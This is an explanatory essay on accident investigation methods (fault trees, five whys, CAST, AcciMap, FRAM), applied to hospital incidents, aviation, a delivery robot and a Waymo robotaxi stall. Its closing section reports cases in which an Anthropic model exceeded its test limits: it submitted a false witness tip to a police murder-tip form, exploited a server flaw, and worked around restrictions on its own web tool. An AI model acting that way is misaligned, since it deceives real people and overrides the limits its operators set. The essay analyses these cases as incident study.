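*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in 300 Australian investigations of serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. Almost every report claimed to take a systems approach, yet 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved and only 19% concerned the organisation. In 32 of the investigations, only people were blamed. Only 6% of the recommendations were rated strong, meaning that they relied little on staff changing their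 behaviour.

These ratings are based on the assumption that changing equipment works better than reminding people to be careful. It probably does, since new staff have not heard the reminder and busy staff forget it. But Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trial had tested the recommendations or the process that produced them. The evidence that hospitals choose such remedies is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much harm results.

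Hospitals also give their investigators little time and guidance. At the US hospital, a team of six to eight people usually met once or twice and had to report within 30 to 60 days. That is enough time to arrange a training session but not to redesign an operating theatre. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research covering 4,579 recommendations, and none of the studies reported a specific method for producing them. Hospitals may also never learn that a remedy failed. "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference," a senior leader says in *Investigating the investigations*, a 2026 study of health services.

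### What the law asks for

US law requires the NTSB to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. The Board's members adopt a short statement of probable cause, which can name several factors but encourages ranking them. After the Tempe crash, they gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Someone who reads only the probable cause doesn't learn about Uber's role.

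The NTSB must state a probable cause, but its recommendations can go beyond it, so the requirement narrows the report's summary more than the investigation. The law also bars using the Board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its members can criticise a company without deciding who should pay.

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents (Annex 13) are more flexible. Under them, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. They define causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. For contributing factors, they use the looser standard that Indonesia's investigators applied to the Lion Air crash. A country may report causes, contributing factors or both, and reports in the standard format should cover deeper systemic factors as well as immediate ones. The rules allow a system-level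 explanation, but they can't ensure that investigators produce a good one. Indonesia could therefore list its nine factors without ranking them, while Ethiopia named a single probable cause for flight 302.

US vehicle-safety law focuses more closely on components because of the remedy it requires. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle or an item of vehicle equipment must notify NHTSA and the owners, then repair, replace or refund the product free of charge. The defect can be in a component, materials, construction or performance. A federal appeals court ruled in 1975 that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause. NHTSA can therefore act to protect people before anyone has explained the failures.

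A recall, however, changes a product. Waymo could use one to alter how its cars respond to a stopped school bus or to a remote assistant's answer, but hiring more assistants or keeping the cars off the road when school buses run would not repair a vehicle. Other authorities can control how a company operates, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. NHTSA's questions to Waymo about remote assistance also covered much more than the cars. But a recall report has to describe a defect and its repair, so the company writing it has little reason to describe anything it does not intend to repair.

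A narrow mandate can also lead investigators to stop at a component. *Learning from accident investigations* (2010), based on interviews with national boards, concludes that investigators with a broader mandate are more likely to examine an accident from several perspectives. Criminal courts have a narrower task. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) observe in *State of science* that individual responsibility is fundamental to Western criminal law, and that systems thinking has yet to reach the justice system or the media.

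### The interests of those under investigation

An organisation that investigates itself may have reasons to stop early. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that US military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining how equipment was designed and bought, because the officers who usually staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Ding similarly criticises scholars for concentrating on what happens after a military has put its software into service, both in Perrow's theory of normal accidents and in its main rival, the study of how some organisations run dangerous technology reliably. By then, designers have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that they make 70% to 90% of these decisions at the concept stage.

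Ding's clearest case is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system showed its altitude correctly, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the developers only once, for a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

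The count does not prove that the board was protecting anyone, since a board that examines a crew's decisions will mention the captain often. But evidence about the system's development did exist. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors published a report that criticised how the Navy had tested Aegis. They had done the interviews for it before the shootdown. Crews in the tests could often work out when a threat would come and from which direction. A board that wanted to know why the crew misread the display had good reason to ask who designed it and how the Navy tested it.

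After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which soon broadened its own mandate to include history, budgets and politics. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board gave these factors as much weight as the physical cause. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), it warned that many investigations find the technical cause, connect it to a variant of "operator error" and go no further. The response is then only to "fix the technical problem and replace or retrain the individual responsible". The Board included managers among these individuals, which supports Dekker's complaint about inquiries that only look for broken parts further from the accident.

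Organisations can also avoid learning from accidents that happened elsewhere. Cook and Woods call this "distancing through differencing" in a chapter of that name. Their case is a chemical fire during maintenance at a large, high-technology factory, where safety systems put it out automatically. People who reviewed such incidents discounted them by focusing on real or imagined differences between the place, staff and circumstances involved and their own.

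A component finding makes it easier for other companies to dismiss an accident. If a robot company announces that a worn sensor caused its accident, a rival that buys a different sensor can conclude that it has nothing to learn, even though it may inspect its robots just as rarely and send its assistants just as many false warnings. Some differences do matter, and a rival whose robots never travel beside traffic is safer. The rival should therefore ask whether the difference would have prevented the accident, which a different brand of sensor would not have done if it wears out too.

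### Whether wider inquiries let everyone off

In 1994, two American fighter jets mistakenly shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Investigators had almost unlimited resources, but Qureshi recounts that "no culprit emerged". The main reasons lay in the organisation and in how people used technical systems within a complicated command structure. Critics of wide inquiries fear this result because, if everybody contributed, perhaps nobody has to answer for the deaths and the next commander has less reason to be careful.

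Investigators can also find remote causes too easily. Mark Young and colleagues warned in 2004 that investigators could apply the Swiss cheese model too rigidly and search for management failures even where a front-line error mattered most. Reason, whose model had encouraged that search, asked in 2008 whether the shift toward remote causes had gone too far.

The doubt is justified, because remote causes have the same base-rate problem as worn sensors. The robot company was under pressure to save money during all 1,000 trips, so that pressure cannot explain why ten ended in accidents and 990 did not. "Poor safety culture" is an even weaker explanation if the only evidence for it is the accident. An organisational explanation is useful when it identifies a particular decision, as the House committee's did at Boeing, and makes a prediction that can be checked. If the longer interval between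 inspections made accidents more likely, sensor wear should have increased after the change, which the company can check in its records.

The fear about responsibility runs together three tasks that need different stopping points:

- **Explaining** the robot accident means finding out why this trip went wrong when others did not. Investigators can stop when they have accounted for that difference, even if they have found nothing to repair and nobody to blame.
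- **Preventing** the next accident means finding the changes that reduce the danger most for their cost. Some of these, such as driving more slowly beside the cycle lane, would work whether or not the explanation was right.
- **Assigning liability** means deciding who owed the cyclist a duty, failed in it and so caused the injury. A court can hold the company liable without knowing everything that contributed.

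Identifying more causes does not necessarily reduce anyone's share of responsibility, as Halpern's measure illustrates. Investigators who look beyond the failed component can also find more people to hold accountable. If they had stopped at the robot's sensor, nobody would have asked which manager extended the inspection interval or what that manager knew at the time.

The tasks are hard to keep apart in practice because they depend on the same witnesses. A technician who skipped the wheel-sensor test can explain why everybody skipped it, but has good reason to keep quiet if the answer could lead to dismissal or prosecution. Airlines can promise confidentiality to the crews they observe on ordinary flights, but no company can promise that there will be no prosecution after a death. Investigators may therefore have to stop at a component because the people who know more will not talk.

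## Methods that analyse the whole system

Investigators who have the time and authority to look beyond a failed component still have to decide what to examine. A method of analysis gives them questions to ask and a way to record the answers. The most familiar methods start from the accident and work backwards through its causes, and they are good enough for many accidents.

### Fault trees and five whys

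A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could produce it underneath. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is sufficient, and an "and" gate means that all of them have to happen. For the delivery robot, the top event T is "the robot enters the cycle lane". Suppose this can happen in two ways. Either the wheel sensor misjudges the distance (S) and the camera fails to correct it (C), or the wheels slide (W):

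T = (S and C) or W.

Engineers call the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event "minimal cut sets". Here they are {S, C} and {W}. Because {W} has only one member, the company can see that the robot has no backup against sliding.

If the company has probabilities, the tree also ranks repairs. Suppose that on any trip S has a probability of 2%, C of 5% and W of 0.02%. If S and C are independent, the probability of an overrun is about

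0.02 × 0.05 + 0.0002 = 0.0012,

or 12 overruns in 10,000 trips. Halving the sensor errors would prevent five of them, while eliminating sliding would prevent only two.

Leveson (2004) criticises models that treat an accident as a chain of events, but grants that they work well when physical components fail. A fault tree would be sensible for investigating a cracked axle, for example. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she adds that investigators often use fault trees to generate possible scenarios when the physical cause isn't obvious.

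As with the safety budget, the arithmetic underestimates the risk if the sensor and the camera fail for the same reason, such as damp. An analyst can add damp to the tree only if they think of it.

Load and feedback are harder to add to a fault tree. In the earlier example of 40 remote assistants, a car will almost never wait more than two minutes for an answer at 30 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, every new request after the first four minutes waits that long, so no single probability describes the event. A standard fault tree also cannot represent a feedback loop.

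"Five whys", a technique that Toyota made popular, needs no diagram or data. The investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues about five times:

1. Why did the robot roll off the kerb? Its software calculated that it was half a metre further back.
2. Why? The wheel sensor missed some turns.
3. Why? The sensor was worn.
4. Why had nobody replaced it? The next inspection was weeks away.
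5. Why? The company had extended the interval when it doubled the fleet.

In ten minutes the engineers have moved from a sensor to a management decision, which is further than the robot company got. But they could have answered the first question by saying that the camera failed to correct the error, and they would then have ended up discussing how the software works at night. If every "why?" has three true answers, five rounds produce 243 possible chains, and the technique traces only one of them. A team can trace several, but the technique doesn't help it find where they meet.

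### CAST: asking why control failed

Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), uses a different accident model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines have to keep a process within certain limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. The analyst therefore looks for limits that nobody enforced, whether or not anything broke.

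The inputs are the evidence that investigators have collected and a description of who was responsible for what. CAST is a way to analyse and document that evidence, and doesn't tell investigators how to interview a witness or preserve a wreck. *Engineering a Safer World* lists nine steps, which analysts need not take in strict order. They amount to five tasks:

1. Collect the facts. Identify the hazard, the limits that should have prevented it, and the events just before the loss.
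2. Model the control structure. Draw the people, organisations and machines that were supposed to enforce the limits, with the commands that pass down and the feedback that comes back up.
3. Starting with the physical equipment and moving up, find out how each controller's actions contributed and why they seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws that span the structure, such as poor coordination, broken communication and changes that weakened control over the years.
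5. Recommend changes to the structure.

Leveson demonstrates the method on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant where water gets into a storage tank and reacts with a chemical, releasing a gas that kills more than 400 people. A maintenance worker had found water in the tank before the plant restarted production. His manager told him to make it "bone dry", but more water turned up in a sample just before the reaction. An inquiry could stop there and blame the worker.

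A CAST analysis examines what the worker who found water in the tank knew at the time. He was tired, on a fourteen-hour day, and thought the water was condensation, and nobody else checked the tank. The maintenance manager accepted that explanation because he was short of time and staff, and the plant had nobody assigned to investigate such findings. The operations manager, who didn't know about the water, moved a level gauge from the spare tank to the main one because a replacement would take two weeks. The plant manager ordered the restart without knowing about either the water or the missing gauge. He was afraid that head office would move production to Mexico, and the plant had had very few accidents in 30 years.

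None of them had to be careless for this to happen, and each answer suggests a different change, such as an independent check of the tank or a formal system for reporting problems. But the accident Leveson chose was invented to train investigators, and its evidence fits together better than real evidence usually does, so the example explains the procedure but doesn't test it.

Her example of a flaw that spans the structure is the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen in Germany, which happened after an air traffic controller and an automatic collision-avoidance system gave conflicting instructions. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed the system. An analyst named Wong drew the communication links that were supposed to exist around the controller and those that were working that night. Maintenance had cut off the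 direct telephone line to neighbouring control centres, and staff at one centre saw the danger and tried to call. A second controller was resting, which managers tolerated when traffic was light. The controller could have used another telephone system but didn't know about it. By the time of the collision, the only complete link was between the two aircraft's avoidance systems, which could advise the crews but not steer the aircraft.

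Analysts using CAST commonly stop too low in the control structure, at the operator's inadequate action. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the method list hindsight bias and narrow views of human error among the traps. Another mistake is to draw the control structure described in the organisation's documents instead of the one that was operating. Poor recommendations can also undermine a good analysis. When staff haven't used a reporting channel, reports tend to recommend training them to use it, although a few questions often reveal that the channel is slow and awkward.

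### AcciMap: placing causes on levels

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung set out AcciMap in 2000, building on Rasmussen's work on how organisations drift towards danger. It uses much the same inputs as CAST but produces a single map. The analyst places each contributing factor on one of six levels, from government down to equipment, and draws arrows to show which factors influenced which.

For the delivery robot, a map could contain the following factors. The entries on the top two levels are additions to the original example.

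| Level | Factor | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy and budgeting | The law sets no inspection interval for delivery robots | The longer inspection interval |
| Regulators and associations | Industry guidance on cameras covers daylight only | The software's treatment of the camera |
| Local government and company management | The city moves the cycle lane; the company doubles the fleet | The lane beside the kerb; the longer inspection interval |
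| Technical and operational management | The company inspects every three months; its software gives the camera little weight after dark | The worn sensor; the overrun |
| Physical processes and people's actions | The assistant disregards a familiar warning; the robot overruns | The overrun; the injury |
| Equipment and surroundings | The sensor is worn; cyclists ride beside the kerb | The overrun; the injury |

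The map shows the city's and the company's decisions side by side, although no one at either organisation knew about the other's. A five-whys chain would probably have included only one.

Most of the analysis consists of deciding which arrows to draw. An analyst should be able to say what evidence supports each one. The counterfactual test helps, and without such a test an analyst can draw an arrow from any regulator to any accident. For example, the arrow from the law to the inspection interval is justified if a legal limit of one month would have made the company inspect monthly.

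The levels also tempt analysts to put something in every row. A box labelled "inadequate regulation" looks like a finding even if nobody has worked out which regulation would have helped. Because the method has no standard list of factors, two analysts can describe the same decision in different words, which makes it hard to combine maps from many accidents.

### FRAM: tracing ordinary variation

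Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) doesn't begin with a failure. Its input is a description of how people and machines normally do the work. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by six aspects. For the function "answer the robot's warning", they could be:

- **Input:** the warning that starts the function.
- **Output:** an instruction to stop or carry on.
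- **Precondition:** a working video link.
- **Resource:** the assistant's attention.
- **Control:** the company's guidance on which warnings matter.
- **Time:** the few seconds before the robot reaches the kerb.

The analyst then describes how much each function varies, links functions when the output of one is an aspect of another, and traces how the variations could combine. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to monitor or reduce the variation. The result is a network of functions, without the levels of an AcciMap.

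Small variations can add up to an accident even if each is acceptable. Suppose the robot aims to stop 60 centimetres short of the kerb. A damp pavement adds 20 centimetres to its stopping distance, a worn sensor that is only just within its limit adds 20, a heavy parcel adds 15, and a slightly late answer from the assistant adds 10. Any three of these leave the robot on the pavement, but all four carry it 5 centimetres past the kerb.

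If the four variations occur independently, each on one trip in ten, all four coincide on one trip in 10,000. But rain may also bring more orders, with heavier parcels and busier assistants. If the pavement is damp on one trip in ten, and each of the other three variations then has an independent, even chance of occurring, all four coincide on one trip in 80. FRAM doesn't require these numbers, and many analyses describe the variation only in words. Its name comes from the idea that ordinary variations can reinforce one another, as vibrations do in resonance.

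The typical difficulty with FRAM is the size of the analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, mention a study that identified 95 functions across three analyses, and warn that FRAM's outputs can be very complex and hard to interpret. An analyst can also show how variations might have combined without showing that they did, so investigators need measurements from the trip itself to explain a particular accident.

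### CAST on the San Francisco robotaxi stall

CAST suits the jams during the San Francisco power cut because the cars and remote assistants mostly did what Waymo had asked of them. The following analysis uses public filings and hearings, so an investigator with access to Waymo's staff and logs could correct it.

The hazard is that driverless cars block a road that emergency vehicles need. Cars should therefore not stop where they block the road, and if one does, somebody must be able to move it within minutes. Five controllers had a part in enforcing these two limits.

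| Controller | What it could do | What it knew | Mistaken assumption (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle software | Cross, wait, pull over or ask for help | Its own view of the junction, and the assistants' answers | An answer will come soon, so it is safe to wait in the lane |
| Remote assistants | Answer a car's question | What that car sent (inferred) | Each request can be treated on its own |
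| Fleet operations | Add assistants, recall cars or suspend the service | Dark signals from noon, power failures at Waymo's own sites by about 3 PM, and a surge in requests at about 5 PM | Smaller outages, and the first hours of this one, are a good guide to the evening |
| State regulators | Set conditions for permits and reporting | Companies' applications and periodic data on stops | If the cars drive safely, the size of the fleet needs no limit |
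| The city | Direct traffic, send warnings and call Waymo's hotline | Reports from the public and its own crews | Waymo will act on warnings and answer the telephone |

The last column is inferred from what each controller did, because the public documents describe actions and policies much more than what people were thinking.

#### Why their actions seemed right

Waiting was a reasonable rule for the software. According to Waymo's filing (2026), assistants usually respond promptly, and a car that guesses wrong at a dark junction could hit somebody. But whether the rule worked depended on how many other cars were asking for help at the same time, which a single car probably could not know.

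Fleet operations had warning signs but also good reasons to keep the service running. Waymo says in a footnote that it began returning cars to its depot at about 3 PM, almost three hours before it suspended the service, because its own facilities had lost power. Its staff therefore knew that the power cut was affecting more than traffic lights. But the cars still on the road were handling the outage, and a suspension would have left passengers to find another way home. Waymo may also have expected to add assistants quickly. KQED reported that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, later told the city's supervisors that the company has "dynamic systems" for adding assistants as demand rises.

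The California Public Utilities Commission had earlier allowed Waymo to start commercial driverless service in San Francisco. The city asked it to reconsider, objecting that the approval set no limit on fleet size and did not require Waymo to report street obstructions. The Commission later began to require data on stops of two minutes or longer. A regulator judging one company's application could reasonably focus on how safely its cars drive, but a fleet's effect on a city during a blackout depends on its size.

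The city had the least power over the fleet and had to deal with the consequences. It had few alternatives to the hotline, though relying on it looks naive after the failed calls of June 2025. Waymo dealt with the June problem only after the mayor sent a text message. According to SFMTA, the mayor contacted the company again on the evening of the power cut.

#### Flaws that span the structure

The worst flaw is a link between two channels that look separate. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had delayed answers to both the cars and the emergency hotline. So when more cars were stuck, it became harder for the city to report a stuck car. A component analysis would examine the assistants and the hotline separately, and might find that each had enough staff for its usual work.

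Warnings from the city also failed to reach the cars in time. Dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 PM and messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area. A Waymo car then blocked another fire crew on the way. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. The fire and emergency departments have since asked Waymo to connect these messages to its software, which suggests that a person had to act on them that evening.

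Neither the company nor the city had a full account of what was happening. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents in city records and thinks it probably missed many. Waymo reports the details of its stops to the Commission but claims confidentiality, so the city can't see where the cars stopped or for how long.

Control had also weakened over time. Waymo kept its early confirmation rule as its fleet grew, and the city found that companies cooperated best while a permit decision was pending. Companies had less incentive to cooperate once they had their permits.

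#### What a component analysis would have missed

A component analysis would probably have recommended better software for dark signals and more remote assistants. Both are worth having, and Waymo has improved the software. The control structure suggests further changes:

1. Have cars pull over before they ask for help, wherever there is room, and limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane. (Inferred from the software's assumption.)
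2. Decide in advance when a power cut is large enough to thin out the fleet, so that operations staff don't have to wait for the queue to grow. (Inferred from the hours between the depot failures and the suspension.)
3. Staff the emergency hotline separately from remote assistance, and test both under the same simulated surge. (Inferred from their simultaneous delays.)
4. Send the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' routing software, and send a confirmation back. (The city's departments proposed the connection; the confirmation is an inference.)
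5. Give depots backup power, or arrange other places to park. (Inferred; Waymo has not said that the depot failures slowed the recall.)
6. Require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and rehearse them with the city. (SFMTA proposed this.)
7. Give the city the times and places of stops, so that it can plan around them. (SFMTA proposed this too.)

Waymo would dispute some of this list. It told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements. At the supervisors' hearing, it described a new way of prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff, but declined to say when it would have more capacity.

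Crowds and heavy traffic caused the fleet's next large jam, on 4 July 2026. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Software for dark signals could not have helped. Pulling over early and rehearsing with the city might have, though pulling over would be difficult on a street full of people. The mayor asked in a letter to the state that companies prove they are ready for large events before they deploy, and legislators have since proposed a bill on coordination between robotaxi companies and emergency crews (KQED, 2026).

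In August, CPUC (2026) recorded that Waymo had added procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions to a pending application after Commission staff asked for more information. These procedures protect riders, but the hazard in this analysis is mainly to people waiting for an ambulance.

An experienced observer can reach system-level conclusions without a formal method. Two days after the power cut, Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The city also developed its proposals without drawing a control structure. A sceptic could therefore say that CAST was unnecessary here, but it put the filings side by side, which revealed the shared surge and the depot failures. CAST would be more useful to an investigator who had less experience than Koopman, or who worked for the company and would prefer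 not to examine fleet operations.

### What published analyses find

Hulme and colleagues searched four databases and found 73 journal articles, published between 1990 and July 2018, that used these methods on real accidents. Twenty used AcciMap, six used CAST and four used FRAM. The other 43 used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a checklist based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. Analysts use it to sort causes into 19 categories on four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. The fixed categories make it easy to count causes across hundreds of accidents, and 60% of the HFACS studies included some statistical analysis.

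Across the studies Hulme and colleagues reviewed, analysts found more factors among equipment, staff and operating processes than at the higher levels of the system. The reviewers conclude that these applications show little evidence of a whole-system approach in practice. They also found that studies using AcciMap, HFACS and CAST concentrated on errors, failures and deficiencies, although the theories behind the methods hold that normal work contributes to accidents too.

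They think the most likely reason is the available data. Most accident reports and incident databases describe the people and machines closest to the event, and an analyst can't map a ministry's budget decision if no one recorded it. Leveson makes the same complaint about applying CAST to existing reports, which often lack crucial information. If this is right, a better method will achieve little unless investigators use it while collecting evidence.

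The review can't settle which method is best, because it compares studies of different accidents. A method with more high-level findings may just have had better-documented cases. The review leaves out official investigation reports, where much of the practical work appears. It doesn't examine whether the recommended changes prevented accidents, and it suggests that future research check whether the proposed remedies follow from the findings. The small comparison at an English mental health trust, where a new method barely changed the recommendations, is a reason to worry that they don't.

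### Leveson against Hollnagel

Hollnagel has complained for years that the usual approach to safety, which he calls "Safety-I", looks only at what goes wrong. He recommends adding "Safety-II", which studies why work usually goes right. FRAM fits Safety-II because it starts from ordinary work.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works the way he describes. For example, he says practitioners believe that designers can foresee everything that could go wrong, but engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". He also writes that engineers see people as components whose successes and failures they can describe in the same way as a machine's. Leveson asks who these engineers are, since he gives almost no citations. She thinks he confuses workplace safety, which protects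 employees, with the separate field of making products and systems safe.

Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She argues that it puts almost all the emphasis on the behaviour of human operators, while properties such as resilience have to be designed into the whole system. She compares it to old practices in industries that had many accidents and blamed them on operators. Her alternative, which she labels Safety-III, is the systems approach that American aerospace and defence engineers have developed since the 1950s, with her extensions.

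Researchers disagree about what counts as a systems method. Hulme and colleagues class FRAM with CAST and AcciMap as systems thinking, but Leveson discusses FRAM under linear chain-of-events models, alongside the domino and Swiss cheese models.

Leveson is right that a claim about what engineers believe needs evidence from engineers. But published analyses, including those that use her own method, concentrate on failures, which suggests that Hollnagel has identified a real habit even if he has described its source badly. The audits of ordinary flights also support studying normal work, because they recorded recoveries that accident reports leave out. These audits observe operators, but their findings can lead to changes in design.

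Leveson and Hollnagel differ less in practice than in their language. Leveson complains that Hollnagel attacks existing practices for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II, and she grants that a few parts of Safety-II might be useful. An investigator of the San Francisco stall would want answers to the questions that both approaches raise. An analyst who follows Leveson asks which limits nobody enforced, while one who follows Hollnagel asks how the cars managed to cross more than 7,000 dark signals and what changed at about 5 PM.

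Hollnagel and Leveson disagree more substantially about money. Hollnagel says that preventing accidents competes with productivity. Leveson replies that accidents are very costly and that the most effective safety measures increase productivity, partly because operators who don't fear causing a tragedy can concentrate on efficiency. That may be true over many years, but it is doubtful for any given month. A company that keeps twenty spare remote assistants pays them every evening but benefits only during a surge. The pressure that Rasmussen described comes from managers who notice this expense immediately and may never experience a surge.

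### Whether two analysts would agree

All three methods depend on judgement. The analyst decides where the system boundary lies, which controllers or functions to include and which arrows to draw. Leveson acknowledges that no algorithm can pick out the most important recommendations, and that political and situational factors will always affect the choice. If two competent teams would produce different findings from the same evidence, a company can't know how much a report's findings depend on who did the analysis.

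A fair test gives several teams the same file and compares their findings without letting them confer. Simple percentages can be misleading. Suppose two analysts sort 100 factors into "front line" and "higher level". Each puts 80 in the front-line group, and they agree on 80 factors in total. If they had sorted at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

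of the factors. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these analysts agree much less than "80%" suggests. Correcting for chance matters in accident analysis because so many factors fall in the front-line group that analysts would often agree by chance.

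HFACS is the easiest of these methods to test in this way because its analysts choose from fixed categories. With AcciMap, someone must first decide whether "fleet expansion" and "growth without extra inspections" are the same factor. High agreement doesn't make an analysis accurate, since ten teams using five whys might all finish at the worn sensor, score a perfect 1, and miss the camera. When two CAST teams differ, the company may learn something by asking why, particularly if one interviewed a controller that the other left out.

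Analysts can make disagreements easier to resolve by recording the evidence for each link and marking inferences. In the San Francisco analysis, anyone who obtains Waymo's staffing records can check whether the hotline and remote assistance slowed down for the same reason.

### Cost and prevented accidents

A whole-system analysis takes longer than the five whys, and the work grows faster than the system. An analyst might need to check communication between 10 pairs of controllers in a system with five controllers, and 190 pairs in a system with 20. Leveson accepts that considering everything is neither practical nor cost-effective. She recommends starting with the physical events and moving up only to the controllers that help explain them. In one analysis of an aircraft that took off from the wrong runway, the pilots had an out-of-date airport map, so the analysts examined the company that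 supplied it and the regulator's rules on keeping maps current, without needing to examine every other supplier.

A CAST analysis can produce more recommendations than an organisation can carry out. Leveson suggests choosing those that would affect the largest number of future accidents. A company can also save the full method for a few events. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to decide clearly which incidents, including near misses, warrant an investigation. A near miss that involved several departments may warrant CAST more than an injury with a simple cause.

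A full analysis is worth the extra cost if it prevents enough accidents. If it costs the robot company €20,000 more than five whys, and an accident costs €100,000, the method pays for itself if every five analyses prevent one additional accident. That seems achievable but would be hard to prove. Suppose companies that use five whys average ten accidents a year and those that use CAST average eight. In any one year, the difference between two such companies would typically vary by about four accidents through chance alone, twice the size of the effect. Researchers would need to follow about 35 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Even then, companies that choose CAST may be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

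The simpler methods, including the hospitals' root cause analyses, also lack proof. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring something that happens more often than accidents. The robot company could count how often its robots cross the kerb line by any distance, before and after each change, and a robotaxi operator could count the minutes its cars block a lane. The Energy Institute also wants operators to share what they learn widely and analyse it by theme across the industry, which would let researchers study accidents from more than one company.

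## AI agents: the model and everything around it

Accidents with AI agents are recent, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that built the agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or running code. The model can act only through what surrounds it, even though it is the obvious component to blame when an agent does harm. People write its instructions, give it tools and permissions, and set up the environment in which it runs. Other people monitor it and respond to alerts, often with deadlines to meet.

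### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, as if it were a witness, that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police filed the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

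Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. According to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms.

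The last column of this table is inferred from the published accounts:

| Part of the system | What it contributed | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Invented a witness statement and sent it | Training to recognise when a real person will receive a message |
| Instructions | Did not rule out submitting forms | A ban on submitting forms |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model submit forms on live sites | A person's approval before each submission |
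| Test environment | Used real web pages | Offline copies of the pages |
| Monitoring | Did not reveal the tip for ten weeks | An immediate alert |
| People who respond | Told the police nine days after finding the tip | Notice on the same day |

Any one of the first four changes could have prevented the tip, so each of those rows passes the counterfactual test. "The model misbehaved" refers to the first row, and "the user misconfigured it" refers to the second or third. Either statement could be true, but it would still be only a component finding. The task required real websites, so a third common explanation, "the sandbox leaked", would be wrong here (a sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software safely).

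### "Persistence" as a cause

Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

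Saying that Claude worked around the restriction because it tends to work around restrictions describes what the cases have in common but doesn't explain why they happened. Persistence also doesn't fit every case. Nothing had blocked Claude when it wrote to the police, and Anthropic's provisional reading is that it was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. That looks more like a misunderstanding of the website than persistence.

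A model's persistence explains more if something in training produced it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. If those rewards caused the persistence, a model trained without them should stop more often when it meets an obstacle, and Anthropic can test this.

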